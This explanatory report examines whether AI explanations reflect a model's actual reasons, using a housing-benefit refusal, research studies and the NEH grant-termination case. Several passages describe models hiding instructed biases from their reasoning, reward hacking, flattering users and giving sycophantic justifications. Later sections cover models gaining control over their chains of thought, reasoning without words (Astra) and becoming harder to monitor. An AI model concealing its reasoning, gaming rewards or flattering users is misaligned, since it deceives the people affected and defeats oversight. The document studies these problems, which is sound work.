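Nobody will delete the note unless somebody suspects that it matters. The automated search by Arcuschin and colleagues helps by proposing factors to test, but it can't test any that it doesn't propose. To check how well it detects known biases, they ran 80 tests in which they instructed a model to favour or disfavour applicants with certain traits. In half of the tests, they also told the model to keep this out of its reasoning. The search caught 34 of these 40 secret biases and missed the other six because it misclassified ordinary financial reasoning as a mention of the bias. An office that finds no hidden bias can therefore be somewhat reassured, but it can't rule one out.

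Changing one thing at a time can also miss a cause when another is enough to produce the same result. In the invented results, the model refused only when both the high income and the note were present. If either had been enough, removing just one would not have changed the refusal, and the test would have missed both causes.

| Income | Note | Result if the model needs both | Result if either is enough |
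|---|---|---|---|
| Above the limit | Present | Refuse | Refuse |
| Above the limit | Deleted | Grant | Refuse |
| Below the limit | Present | Grant | Refuse |
| Below the limit | Deleted | Grant | Grant |

In the last column, changing only the income or only the note makes no difference, because each was enough for a refusal. An office that tried only single changes would wrongly conclude that neither mattered. It has to change both together to see their effect. With ten factors of this kind there are 45 pairs and 1,024 combinations, so the office would have to choose the most likely ones to test.

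The documents in the altered file also have to agree with each other. If the office lowers the income on the payslips but not on the application form, the model may refuse the application because the documents conflict, and the test won't show whether the lower income affected the decision.

Reruns of one file show what the model does with that file. To learn whether the note matters in general, the office needs many files, each run with and without it. Arcuschin and colleagues use McNemar's test, which ignores files whose result stayed the same and compares the changes in each direction. If adding the note to 200 files turns 30 grants into refusals and 6 refusals into grants, the test statistic is

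(30 − 6)² / (30 + 6) = 16

Chance alone would produce a value that large less than once in 10,000 tries. An office that tests 20 factors needs a stricter threshold for each, because at the usual 5% level about one in 20 factors with no effect would seem to matter. Arcuschin and colleagues divide the 5% by the number of factors.

### Do explanations help anyone predict a model?

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, ran a test like this on a large scale. They used 18 models and 7,000 pairs of cases, mostly descriptions of people from public datasets on subjects such as heart disease, income and staff turnover. The two cases in a pair differed in one or two features. Five other models saw the first model's answer to one case and predicted its answer to the other, both with and without its explanation. If A is the share of correct predictions, the score is

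gain = (A with explanation − A without) / (1 − A without)

Depending on the model, the explanations removed 11% to 37% of prediction errors, after subtracting any they added.

In the housing table, a reader who always expects the original result to repeat is right about four of the six versions. A reader who uses the stated reason is right about five, which removes one of the two errors, a gain of 50%. But an officer who knows the income limit would predict five correctly without reading the explanation, so her gain is zero.

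The same thing can happen when another model makes the predictions. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) had language models predict the outputs of programs that sort texts into categories. The predictors scored above 0.7 on several datasets without any explanations or examples, apparently because they mostly did the sorting themselves. Explanations made only a small difference. The researchers recommend including more cases that the tested program gets wrong, since those are the most informative about how it behaves. A housing office could do this by choosing files on which the model's recommendation departs from the rules.

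Mayne and colleagues accounted for this shortcut by comparing predictions with and without the explanation. Their result is good evidence that explanations carry useful information, but weaker evidence that models know their own reasons. When they replaced a model's explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer, the substitute provided about nine-tenths of the gain. The model's own explanation was better by only 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points, though the advantage appeared in all five families.

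Between 5% and 15% of the explanations were so misleading that all five predictors got the second case wrong. In one moral dilemma, a car could continue straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, citing a principle of "not taking active measures". When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved. The stated principle was neutral and respectable, but anyone who relied on it would have wrongly predicted that the model would continue straight again.

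The gain was only 6% on these moral dilemmas, compared with 43% on predicting diabetes. Deciding whether to waive the income limit for hardship is probably more like the dilemmas, because it requires a judgment about what matters. Some failures occurred because models gave different answers to the same case, which no explanation could predict. But even with this inconsistency, two models that the researchers ran repeatedly could have reached gains of 78% and 91%, and they reached only about 35%.

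Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, found that people also predicted a "robot's" answers to follow-up questions more accurately after reading its explanation of an earlier answer. In parallel tests with model judges, chains of thought raised accuracy by 30 percentage points for the weaker judge and 15 for the stronger one, while explanations written after the answer raised it by 32 and 16. The models were fairly old, and the size of the gain depended heavily on how the researchers altered the questions. Still, the explanations written afterward could not have produced the answer and were just as useful for predicting new ones, so an explanation can pass this test without being a record of how the model reached its answer.

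### Training models to disclose more

Developers can also train a model to disclose what influenced it. *Teaching Models to Verbalize Reward Hacking in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) applies this to reward hacking, in which a model finds a shortcut to a high reward instead of doing the task properly. The researchers rewrote chains of thought to include an admission that the model had relied on a cue in the prompt, then trained a model on them. In *Beyond the Black Box*, a post from Scale AI, the company behind the research, Siegel (2025) reports that disclosure rose from 11% to 94%.

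Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, used reruns to train a model. They ran the model on a question with a planted cue and again without it. A second model read the chain of thought from the first run and predicted the answer in the second. If the prediction was wrong, the first model rewrote its chain, usually to state the cue's influence, until the prediction was right. Training then favoured chains that led to correct predictions. The model could not succeed by mentioning every cue, because claiming an influence that a cue did not have also led to wrong predictions.

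Before training, the second model detected only 12% of the cases in which a cue changed GPT-OSS-120B's answer to questions about whether one sentence follows from another. After training, it detected 87%, with false alarms in under 3% of the other cases. If the caseworker's note behaved like those cues, and the office initially put the chance that the note decided a refusal at 10%, a text that omitted the note would lower that chance to 8.9% before training and to 1.4% afterwards.

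The training does not stop the model from following the cue. In one example, a user had eaten her husband's last doughnut and said she thought it was no big deal. Before training, the model agreed without mentioning her opinion. After training, it wrote that it would normally call this unacceptable, but "I will adjust my response to align with your perspective". A housing officer who read something similar about the note would know to disregard the recommendation.

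Evidence is mixed on whether such gains carry over to new influences. For the largest Qwen model that Hase and Potts tested, a score combining detections and false alarms rose from 35% to 70% on cues left out of training. It rose only from 53% to 57% on cues against an option, such as a comment marking it as incorrect. Training on cues did not help with more ordinary changes to a question, such as asking about a different substance, and training specifically on those changes improved predictions by only about 2 points.

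Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026), in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, found a similar limit in two small models. They inserted a single word, such as "secretly", or an opinion, such as "My teacher believes the answer is A". They then rewarded explanations, given after the answer, that mentioned the insertion if and only if it had changed the answer. The correlation between whether the insertion changed the answer and whether the explanation mentioned it rose from near zero to as much as 0.664, and reached 0.691 on datasets left out of the training. If the insertion changed half of the answers and half of the explanations mentioned it, a correlation of 0.664 would mean that the two matched in 83% of cases.

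But when Cheah and colleagues trained a model on inserted words and tested it on opinions, the correlation was only 0.178, which on the same assumption is a 59% match. The other model showed no such transfer, and training on opinions and testing on words produced none either. The researchers also recorded which insertions mattered before training and did not update that record as the models changed. Some of the improvement may therefore come from changes in the models' answers rather than from better explanations.

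*Self-Interpretability* (Plunkett, 2025) is more encouraging. Models could report, in numbers, how much weight they had learned to give different attributes when making a choice. Training made these reports more accurate, including for decisions it had not covered. An office would want to know something close to this about a hardship decision, though the caseworker's note is a different kind of influence from an attribute a model has learned to weigh.

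Developers could instead train a model to give the same answer with and without a cue. This could remove the influence of the note, but *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (2026) reports that such training doesn't teach a model which cues to ignore. An office wants its model to ignore "refused last year" but still consider a caseworker's note that one payslip is a duplicate. Whatever method the developer uses, a high disclosure rate on the developer's own cues is weak evidence that the model will disclose the influence of notes, surnames or writing style until somebody tests those too.

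### What can looking inside the model add?

Researchers can also look for an influence in the model's internal activity, not just its text. Activation patching, which Pres and colleagues describe, copies part of that activity from one run into another. If a model is completing "Paris is the capital of" and the researcher copies in activity from "Rome is the capital of", the answer may change from France to Italy. This helps locate the part of the model that holds information about the country.

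The housing office could in principle copy the model's internal activity from a run without the note into a run with it. If the recommendation changed, the office would learn something about where in the model the note had its effect. But the office already knows that the note had an effect, because it reran the model without the note, which takes much less work.

Šekrst describes an experiment with a different method, which removed the information in one reasoning step from the model's parameters and then measured the effect on the answer. This method tries to stop the model from working the information out again, which it might do if the step were only deleted from the text. Here too, some steps affected the answer and others did not.

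Inspecting a model's internals would be most useful for finding influences that nobody had thought to test. It has had some success with known influences. Arcuschin and colleagues cite the hiring study by Karvonen and Marks as evidence that internal representations of race and gender cause biased decisions.

In *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Nguyen, Cox and colleagues (2026) show that such methods are still uncertain. They trained probes to predict from a model's internal activity whether its chain of thought would mention a planted cue. On hard science questions, a probe ranked a chain that mentioned the cue above one that did not 61–70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. These figures are somewhat optimistic because the researchers chose the best layer using the same data that produced the reported results.

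The researchers also tried steering, which adds a fixed pattern to the model's internal activity to make it mention cues more often. This worked reliably only in the largest of three models (12 billion parameters). Among answers that matched the cue, the share whose chain of thought did not mention the cue fell from 31% to 5% on one set of questions, but only from 33% to 23% and from 39% to 37% on two others. A steered model may also mention a cue that did not affect its answer, so more frequent mentions do not necessarily make its chain of thought more faithful.

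As of 2026, inspecting a model's internal activity can suggest what to test and sometimes expose an invented step, but it usually cannot establish why the model refused a particular applicant. A probe that is right two times in three is weak evidence about a single case, and tracing even a short prompt can take a person hours. An agency that rents a model from a provider normally has no access to its internal activity. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) examines whether models can learn to describe their own mechanisms, but those descriptions would also need to be checked.

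### Letting a written rule decide

The office could avoid much of the problem by having the model only extract facts, as *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* recommends, such as the pay on each payslip and the number of people in the household. A program written by officials would then apply the rule:

```
income = sum(payslips)             # 25,800
limit  = limits[household_size]    # 25,000
if income > limit:
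    refuse("income above the limit")
```

The reason for the refusal is now the line of code that ran. The program never receives the note, so the note cannot affect this part of the decision. Anyone can rerun the program on the same facts and get the same result.

*Lie to Me* describes a related method called Faithful CoT, in which a language model translates each question into code, which a computer then runs. The executed steps are faithful by construction, but the method works only where such a translation is possible. The model also writes a new program for every question, so in a housing office the note could influence which program it wrote. It would be safer for officials to write the rule once, test it, and use it for everybody.

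The office should also make sure that a computer actually runs the program. Cheah and colleagues describe a method in which a model translates a problem into the programming language Prolog and then imitates the program's execution in text. This imitation is itself a chain of thought and may contain invented steps, which a comparison with a real run can reveal.

This leaves doubt about the facts that the model extracts. Suppose a decision depends on 15 facts and the model gets each one right 99% of the time. If the errors are independent, all 15 will be right in only 86% of files (0.99¹⁵). The note could also affect the extraction, for example by making the model more likely to count a one-off bonus as regular pay. The office can test for this by deleting the note and checking whether any extracted fact changes.

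A wrong figure is much easier to find than a hidden reason for a recommendation, because an officer or the applicant can compare each figure with the document it came from. Once somebody corrects the figure, the program will produce the right result.

Many benefit rules suit this design, and the study of misleading refusal letters had already turned seven sets of rules into exact programs. A hardship waiver is harder to handle this way. If the program has a field for hardship and the model fills it with "no", the program will accurately report that it refused the waiver because there was no hardship. But the model made the important decision when it filled in the field, and its reasons for doing so are as uncertain as before. The office could have an officer fill in that field, or break hardship down into facts such as rent, debts and illness. Using such facts makes the reasons clearer but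 may exclude a family whose difficulties nobody foresaw.

### The model's behaviour and the officer's

All these tests are about the model, so they do not show whether the officer refused the applicant because of the income or out of dislike.

The office cannot rerun an officer's decision, but it could compare groups, as the experiments on judges did. It could give similar files to different officers, attach the model's recommendation to only some of the files, and compare the decisions. It could also mix in test files whose recommendations contain a known mistake, such as a payslip counted twice, and see how many officers notice. If most of them sign the recommendation anyway, the office has good evidence that its officers are not checking the reasons they adopt.

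## What happened when an agency relied on machine-written reasons?

In early April 2025, the US government terminated more than 1,400 grants, worth over $100 million, that the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) had awarded to scholars, museums and other organisations. Officials had used ChatGPT to write short reasons for ending many of them. In *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities*, Judge McMahon (2026) used emails, spreadsheets and sworn testimony to reconstruct how the officials had chosen the grants. She declared the terminations unlawful on 7 May 2026.

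### Three weeks at the endowment

Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), which President Trump had created in January 2025, ran the review. Both were in their twenties, and neither had worked in government, administered grants or assessed humanities projects before. The President had ordered agencies to end funding connected with "diversity, equity, and inclusion" (DEI). NEH staff had already rated each grant awarded since President Biden took office as high, medium, low or not applicable for its connection with DEI and related subjects.

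By the time Fox and Cavanaugh met NEH's leaders on 12 March, Fox had searched the grant descriptions for words such as "tribal", "equality" and "gay" and sorted grants into "Craziest Grants" and "Other Bad Grants". He then looked for more grants to end among those that staff had rated not applicable. He gave ChatGPT each grant's short description from a spreadsheet and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" He told it to respond factually in under 120 characters, starting with "Yes." or "No." followed by a brief explanation. Fox copied the explanations word for word into a spreadsheet column headed "DEI Rationale". He and Cavanaugh did not read the grant applications.

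NEH's acting chairman, Michael McDonald, did not know that ChatGPT had written the rationales. On 1 April he asked Fox to spare projects whose rationale showed no connection with DEI, but conceded that "it's your decision". Fox and Cavanaugh refused. DOGE staff drafted the termination letters, typed McDonald's name at the bottom and sent them from an address outside NEH. They listed about 1,477 grants for cancellation and spared only about 40, mostly archival projects such as the papers of George Washington.

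The grantees did not receive ChatGPT's reasons. One version of the letter said their grants no longer served the agency's priorities and that NEH was redirecting its money to further the President's agenda. It also said they had materially failed to comply with the terms of their grants, though DOGE had not checked whether any of them had. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Authors Guild v. National Endowment for the Humanities*, the plaintiffs alleged that the government wanted the money for a proposed National Garden of American Heroes. McMahon's ruling does not rest on that allegation.

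The prompt became known only because of the lawsuit. The government first gave the court 27 documents as its administrative record, and none showed any use of AI. After McMahon ordered a fuller record and allowed the plaintiffs to gather evidence, the government produced about 3,700 more.

### The verdict came before the explanation

ChatGPT had to write "Yes." or "No." before its explanation, so the explanation cannot have produced the verdict. McMahon's opinion does not name the version Fox used. In March 2025, ChatGPT offered both GPT-4o, which answered straight away, and reasoning models such as o1. Even if Fox used a reasoning model, the text he copied into his spreadsheet was the explanation written after the verdict.

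The wording also made "Yes" a likely answer. Fox did not define DEI and was unsure how ChatGPT understood it. The words "at all" meant that any connection to DEI was enough, and most humanities projects have something to do with culture, history or a community. ChatGPT answered "Yes" for a study of how the plastics industry influenced city building codes, with a rationale that summarised the project and added "#DEI". At almost 180 characters, the rationale also exceeded the length limit.

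Some of the rationales fail as rules for predicting how DOGE would decide similar grants. One grant would have paid to digitise recordings of Boston Pops concerts, and ChatGPT's rationale was that preserving historical recordings promotes DEI by sharing "valuable cultural heritage". By that reasoning, a grant for George Washington's papers should count as DEI too. But DOGE kept that grant, and Cavanaugh testified that a grant related to DEI could not be on the list to keep.

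In other cases the rationale probably does point to what made the difference. ChatGPT answered "Yes" for a discussion series about Chinese American veterans, with the rationale that the series would recognise their contributions, and "No" for a programme in which veterans and other people in West Texas discussed war literature. McMahon concluded that race made the difference. The comparison supports her conclusion, but the projects also differed in other ways, so it is weaker evidence than a counterfactual test that changed only the veterans' ethnicity.

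McMahon also suggested that ChatGPT might have inferred from the repeated requests that Fox wanted reasons to end grants, and supplied them to please him. This is possible, but the question was so loose that it could have produced most of these answers anyway. Somebody could test this by running the same descriptions through the same model after adding a definition of DEI to the question and removing the words "at all".

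It is also unclear how many grants a "No" would have saved. McMahon found that officials had marked 1,057 grants as DEI and terminated them on that basis alone. If about 1,477 grants were on the lists to cancel, roughly 420 of them were unmarked. About 40 more unmarked grants survived, so DOGE cancelled about 91% of the roughly 460 unmarked grants. This is only a rough guide to what would have happened to the marked grants without the DEI label, because the two groups may have differed in other ways. But it fits McMahon's separate finding that officials targeted grants because the Biden administration had awarded them. For many of the 1,057, either the DEI label or the award date may have been enough for cancellation.

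*A Judicial Wake-Up Call on Government by AI* (Ascher, 2026) therefore overstates ChatGPT's role by describing its outputs as the basis for terminating more than 1,400 grants.

### Whose classification was it?

The government argued that if anyone had classified grants by viewpoint, it was ChatGPT, and that Fox had used the tool only to bring out context. McMahon rejected this argument because DOGE had chosen the tool, written the prompt, set the criterion and then adopted the answers. She compared the argument to that of a lawyer who blames ChatGPT for invented cases in a brief. She held that once the government adopts such classifications in its official actions, they are "the Government's own for constitutional purposes".

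Fox called ChatGPT's answers an "intermediary step". But neither he nor the government could name a grant he had spared because he disagreed with ChatGPT's rationale, and McMahon found no evidence that he or Cavanaugh had meaningfully reviewed any of the answers.

The absence of any such example is strong evidence. Suppose each of the 1,057 DEI labels had only a 1% chance of being clearly wrong, and a reviewer had a 50% chance of noticing each clear error. The probability that he would never overrule a label would be 0.995¹⁰⁵⁷, or about 0.5%. The real error rate was probably much higher. When lawyers showed McDonald some of the rationales, he disagreed with several, including the one for labelling a plan to digitise books with movable flaps as DEI.

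Fox defended some of the labels under oath. One was for a documentary about the 1873 Colfax Massacre, in which white attackers killed Black people in Louisiana. ChatGPT had labeled the film DEI because the massacre had affected Black civil rights. Fox agreed, saying the film was "focused on a singular race". He testified long after the decision, and people are often wrong about their own reasons, but an official is unlikely to invent a reason that damages the government's case. McDonald's testimony that he had been "the final decider" was more convenient for the government. McMahon, who called his name on the letters a "fig leaf", rejected that testimony because his own email contradicted it.

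### What the court decided, and what it left open

McMahon ruled against the government on three grounds:

- **Free speech.** Officials ended grants because of the viewpoints they associated with them, and because of the grants' association with the Biden administration. The First Amendment forbids both.
- **Equal protection.** Officials used race, religion, sex and other protected characteristics to select grants, which the Fifth Amendment forbids without a justification that the government could not supply.
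- **Lack of authority.** Congress gave the power over these grants to NEH's chair. It gave DOGE none.

None of these grounds required her to decide whether ChatGPT's rationales were faithful. She also did not rule on the plaintiffs' claim that the terminations were arbitrary under the Administrative Procedure Act. Recent Supreme Court orders had made it doubtful that her court could hear that claim, and the plaintiffs did not need it to win. So the case does not settle whether a machine-written rationale can be the satisfactory explanation that *State Farm* requires.

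In her equal protection ruling, McMahon treated the rationales as evidence of how ChatGPT had reached its answers. She wrote that in hundreds of instances the rationales made clear that ChatGPT had classified a grant "solely" because of a protected trait. The experiments with language models do not support such a firm conclusion from text written after the answer. ChatGPT might have answered "Yes" for some other reason and then written the most obvious justification.

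But her ruling does not depend on this. One rationale reads, "The book explores a Black-led project." An official who adopts that sentence as the ground for ending a grant has used race to end it, whatever led the model to write the sentence. The same reasoning would not help the housing benefit applicant in the same way. Income above the limit is a lawful ground, so if the caseworker's note really decided her case, an official who adopted the model's text would hide the problem.

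Ascher calls the exchanges with ChatGPT a "smoking gun" of a kind extremely rare in constitutional cases. The prompt is probably more important than the answers, because an official wrote it before the decisions and included the criterion he was applying. An agency with the same aim could have chosen the grants privately and then asked a model for neutral justifications, such as overlap with other projects or limited public interest, which it would very likely have written fluently. The plaintiffs would then have had to prove pretext, which is much harder.

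McMahon ordered the government to rescind the termination letters but did not order it to pay the money immediately. She also barred it from ending the grants again on the same or similar grounds. By 30 June 2026, NEH had begun restoring the grants, according to the Free Speech Center's *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities* (2026). Neither that summary nor Ascher's article of 2 July mentions an appeal by the government. McMahon sits in a trial court, so her ruling does not bind other judges.

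### Does a signature make the reasons the agency's own?

McDonald's signature counted for little because he had not made the decision. The legal question is harder when an official who does have authority receives a machine-written text and signs it.

Jones and Ünel hold that courts will mostly judge the final text, however the agency drafted it. This fits how courts already treat human drafting. Junior staff write much of what senior officials sign, and under *Morgan* a court will rarely ask how carefully an official read it. If the text gives lawful grounds, connects them to the evidence and answers the main objections, most judges would probably have no reason to ask whether a machine wrote the first draft.

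Ascher and Lewis argue that an agency that rubber-stamps a model's output abandons its duty to deliberate. On their view, the official has failed to do the job Congress gave her, even if the text is sound. In his article on the NEH case, Ascher argues for the same reason that agencies should use language models only as far as accountable officials can meaningfully review and validate the work.

Suppose an officer reads the five steps in the housing case, adds up the payslips, checks the limit, agrees and signs. Jones and Ünel would expect a court to uphold the refusal, and Ascher and Lewis should not object either. Her own reason is then income, whatever influenced the model. The refusal may still be unfair if she would have used her discretion differently without the model's recommendation.

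If the office expects the officer to clear 40 files in an eight-hour day, she has 12 minutes for each. She can add up twelve payslips and look up a limit in that time, so she can still deliberate on a simple file, but she has far too little time to decide whether a family's debts and illness justify waiving the limit. If the model has written a page of sensible argument against a waiver, she will probably skim it, find nothing obviously wrong and sign. The signed text may be identical to one that another officer spent a morning considering.

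Fox and Cavanaugh could have had about as much time as this officer. McMahon's opinion cites 1,162 spreadsheet rows of descriptions that Fox submitted to ChatGPT. If they had split the rows and worked eight-hour weekdays on nothing else between 12 March and 2 April, they could have spent almost 12 minutes on each. But more time would not have let them check the labels properly, because nobody had defined DEI. Without a definition, a reviewer can only say whether a label feels right to him, and can't find out whether it is wrong as an officer can with an income figure.

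Jones and Ünel are probably right about what courts will do in most cases, because a judge who has only the final text cannot distinguish a careful officer from a hurried one. Ascher and Lewis can still be right about the duty, but evidence of whether officials fulfilled it has to come from outside the text, such as how long they spent on each file and how often they overruled the model. In the NEH case, McMahon learned more about the review from the lack of any overruled label than from the rationales.

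### A letter that was not a decision

Australian courts ask more directly whether anyone made a decision, but the answer can help the agency. In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), a taxpayer received a letter from the Australian Taxation Office agreeing to accept a lump sum of about A$839,000, which it described as including interest. An officer had entered information into a computer system, which produced the letter from a template. The taxpayer paid, but the tax office later told him that the letter was a mistake and that he still owed a large amount of interest.

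Two of the three judges agreed with the tax office. They held that a decision normally requires both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an outward expression of that conclusion. The officer had not concluded that the office should give up the interest, so the letter was not a decision to do so, even though it looked like one. Justice Kerr dissented. He thought the legal idea of a decision had to adapt to how agencies now use machines, and that people should be able to rely on such a letter.

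Unlike the US government with ChatGPT's classifications, the tax office was able to disown its computer's letter. One important difference is that Fox and Cavanaugh meant to end the grants, whereas nobody at the tax office had meant to give up the interest. Still, *Pintarich* shows a danger in insisting that only a human mind can decide. Suppose the housing office's system sends an applicant a letter granting the benefit, and she signs a lease because of it. Under the majority's approach, the office could argue that it had never decided to grant anything because no officer had considered her case.

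McMahon's approach to adoption is safer for the public because an agency that uses a machine's output in its official actions has to answer for that output, whether or not any official thought about it. A careless agency therefore gains nothing by showing how little its officials did.

### Drafting rules with Gemini

A plan at the US Transportation Department may test the question McMahon left open. ProPublica reported in January 2026 that the department planned to have Google's Gemini draft federal transport regulations. Officials had told staff that the model could produce a draft rule in 20 minutes, and they wanted to go from an idea to a draft ready for White House review in 30 days. According to the report, the department's general counsel told staff that the department did not need perfect rules, only "good enough" ones. The department had already used AI to draft an aviation rule but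 had not yet published it.

A fast first draft does not itself breach any duty to deliberate. An agency normally has to publish a proposed rule, take public comments and respond to the important ones, so officials can still deliberate after the draft is written. Ascher accepts that models may be well suited to reviewing research, setting out competing views and finding weaknesses in a proposal. The risk is greater if officials also use the model to summarise the comments and write the responses, then sign the result on a 30-day timetable, because it may then be impossible to name anyone who weighed the objections.

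People who challenged such a rule would probably have a harder time than the NEH grantees, because Fox's prompt contained the unlawful criterion. A prompt asking for a draft rule on aircraft maintenance would not contain one, and Gemini would supply reasons that sound like an agency's. The challengers would need to find errors in those reasons or show that no official had considered them.

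## What should an agency keep as the record?

Anyone who later wants to know why the housing office refused the applicant will need her file, the office's instructions to the model, access to the same model and any text the model wrote. The office controls most of this, starting with which model it buys, because many products never show the customer the raw chain of thought.

### What text can the office get?

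OpenAI, Anthropic and Google withhold the raw chains of thought of their hosted models and offer summaries instead. OpenAI's developer guide, *Reasoning models*, states that customers still pay for the hidden text and can see how long it was. In one of the guide's examples, the customer could read 162 of the 1,186 tokens the model produced. OpenAI's *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API* gives safety as the reason for showing only summaries.

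OpenAI, like Anthropic, can also return the reasoning in encrypted form, which the customer sends back with the next request so the model can continue from it. The office could file this encrypted text but not read it. It would be useful as evidence only if OpenAI decrypted it, perhaps under a court order, and OpenAI might no longer be able to do that years later.

An office that wants raw chains will mostly have to use open-weight models, such as DeepSeek-R1 or OpenAI's gpt-oss. OpenAI asks companies that host gpt-oss to return the raw chain with each response unless the customer's request excludes it. The chains need little storage. A chain of 20,000 tokens is about 80 kilobytes, so a million of them would fit on an ordinary laptop.

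With a hosted model, the agency has to save the reasoning text when the model generates it. OpenAI normally discards reasoning tokens after each turn of a conversation, so asking the model later why it refused an applicant will not recover them.

Even a summary that the office has requested may not arrive. JD42 reported on OpenAI's developer forum that "concise" summaries had started coming back empty (*'concise' reasoning summary returns null since March 27*). The office's software should check for empty summaries, or the office may discover the gap only when an applicant appeals.

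The office should also label the text it keeps as a summary or the raw chain. OpenAI's sample summary begins "I'm looking at a straightforward question", so someone who found it in a case file could easily mistake it for the raw chain.

### Reasoning without words

A raw chain may also contain less of the reasoning than it once did. Models have normally put each token through a fixed series of calculations, which limits how much reasoning they can do before they write something down. A technique called "recurrent depth" lets a model repeat some of those calculations before it writes the next token, so it needs to write down less.

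In early September 2026, The Information's *OpenAI Technique in 'Astra' Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported that OpenAI had used recurrent depth in its new model, Astra. Kahn (2026), in *Why are AI safety experts alarmed by reports OpenAI's Astra model uses "recurrent depth"?*, reports that part of the model's reasoning is therefore not in natural language. The safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, quoted by Hashim (2026) in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, said that this, if true, "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date". Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and several colleagues replied that the company had limited its use of the technique so that the reasoning stayed legible. Several experts told Kahn they were less worried about Astra than about other companies copying the technique and taking it further.

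All language models do some of their calculation without words, but Astra can do more of it this way than earlier models. This matters to an agency because written reasoning is most likely to affect the answer in complicated files, and the more a model can work out without words, the less of that reasoning it has to write down.

Sometimes the words in a chain of thought mean little to the reader. In 2025, OpenAI and the testing organisation Apollo Research published excerpts from chains by o3, an earlier OpenAI model, in which words such as "disclaim", "watchers" and "overshadow" recurred with meanings a reader could only guess. A housing officer could not check or adopt a step written that way.

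### Can a model control what its reasoning shows?

OpenAI's March 2026 announcement, *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good*, describes a test of 13 models on more than 13,000 tasks. Each task paired an ordinary problem with an instruction about the chain of thought, such as using only lowercase letters or avoiding a certain word. The models' rates of following these instructions ranged from 0.1% to 15.4%. *Reasoning Models Struggle to Control their Chains of Thought*, the paper behind the announcement, reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 complied only 5% of the time with instructions like reasoning about a genetics problem without using the word "chromosome". Models often wrote in the chain that they were breaking the instruction but kept breaking it.

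OpenAI found this reassuring because a model that can't keep a word out of its reasoning probably can't hide a bad intention there either. But the finding was out of date by September. The news site Forkast reports success rates of 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 60.9% for its successor, Astra. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) confirms that Astra has more control over its chain of thought, includes incriminating information less often and is harder to monitor. Most of the evidence that Astra can evade monitoring comes from tests in which OpenAI told it to, and OpenAI found no sign that it conceals reasoning inside innocent-looking text.

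OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026) suggests that this will continue. Better initial training and some design changes improve what models can do without written reasoning. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can increase their control over what they write. The effect of reinforcement learning is not settled, because one small model's control fell more than tenfold during this training in the March study. But OpenAI now expects more intelligent models to be harder to monitor through their chains of thought.

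These tests measure whether a model follows instructions about its wording, so they do not show that Astra conceals its reasons from officials. But somebody in the housing office might add "Do not mention earlier refusals in your reasoning" to the prompt, perhaps just to keep the explanations tidy. An older model would probably mention them anyway, but a model with more control over its wording might leave them out while the caseworker's note still influenced its recommendation. Training on the content of the reasoning can also change what a chain shows without changing what the model does.

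The office needs to keep its full instructions together with the text the model produced from them, because a reader could see the office's instruction in the prompt but could not detect it from the chain of thought.

### When is a chain of thought a federal record?

US federal agencies have a general duty to keep adequate records of their decisions. The National Archives, which oversees these records, sent agencies a memo about AI in August 2026. Under its *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials*, using an AI system does not in itself create a federal record. Whether AI material counts as a record depends on what the agency does with it, including whether officials relied on it in a decision, circulated it or saved it in agency systems.

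Prompts and outputs that an agency saves and uses for official business are probably records, but answers that nobody acts on probably aren't. An agency has not necessarily "received" text that remains only on a provider's platform, even if an employee's question produced it.

Government Executive's *National Archives says agencies' AI use does not automatically create federal records*, which covers a National Archives memo it dates to 21 August, reports that uses of commercial programs such as ChatGPT are probably not records. This is misleading because the National Archives wrote that about the software itself. An official who saves ChatGPT's answer and acts on it has probably created a record.

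If the housing office is a federal agency, the five steps are very likely a federal record when the officer saves them in the case file and relies on them. If she instead reads them on the provider's website, types her own letter and closes the window, the agency could argue that it never received them, even though they may have influenced her just as much.

Even a chain that counts as a record may not last long. The National Archives defines an intermediary record as one that an agency uses to create a later record, and lets the agency destroy it as soon as the later record exists. The chain behind a refusal letter seems to fit this definition. The officer uses its five steps to write the letter, so on a literal reading she could delete them the same day. A separate rule lets an agency destroy transitory records when it no longer needs them. These are records that it needs for less than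 180 days and does not need for any legal or financial obligation.

The office should be wary of the literal reading, because the memo's short definition leaves out a limit. The retention schedule behind the memo has long excluded records that an agency needs as evidence of its decision-making. Agencies' policies must also protect the rights of the people their decisions affect. So whether the office may delete the chain depends partly on whether the chain is evidence of the decision. If the office presents the five steps as its reasons for refusing the applicant, it can hardly treat them as disposable.

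The Federal Records Act governs what an agency must keep and for how long. The administrative record is what a court reviews, and it doesn't include every federal record. An email about the office's heating, for example, may be a federal record, but it doesn't belong in the administrative record of a refusal.

Many courts also let agencies leave internal deliberations out of the administrative record, and an agency may argue that a chain of thought is no different from a clerk's draft. In the humanities grants case, the government's first version of the record showed no use of AI, although a spreadsheet contained ChatGPT's rationales. The memo covers only the Federal Records Act, so it does not resolve these disputes. It is safest to keep the chain of thought until the appeal deadline has passed and any litigation is over.

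### A dossier on the system

Caputo argues that AI requires a new kind of record. In his view, the reasons for an AI system's decision exist, "if anywhere", in patterns of internal activity that people cannot yet interpret. These patterns depend on complicated interactions between a very large number of parameters and a mass of training data. A plain-English explanation is therefore at best a translation that nobody can check against the original. He also worries that an agency might shape explanations to discourage people from appealing.

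He therefore proposes a Model and System Dossier, which would extend the administrative record. For each AI system used in a decision, the agency would document the system's purpose and version, and how the agency had evaluated and monitored it. The housing office's dossier could include its test of the note "refused last year" on 200 files.

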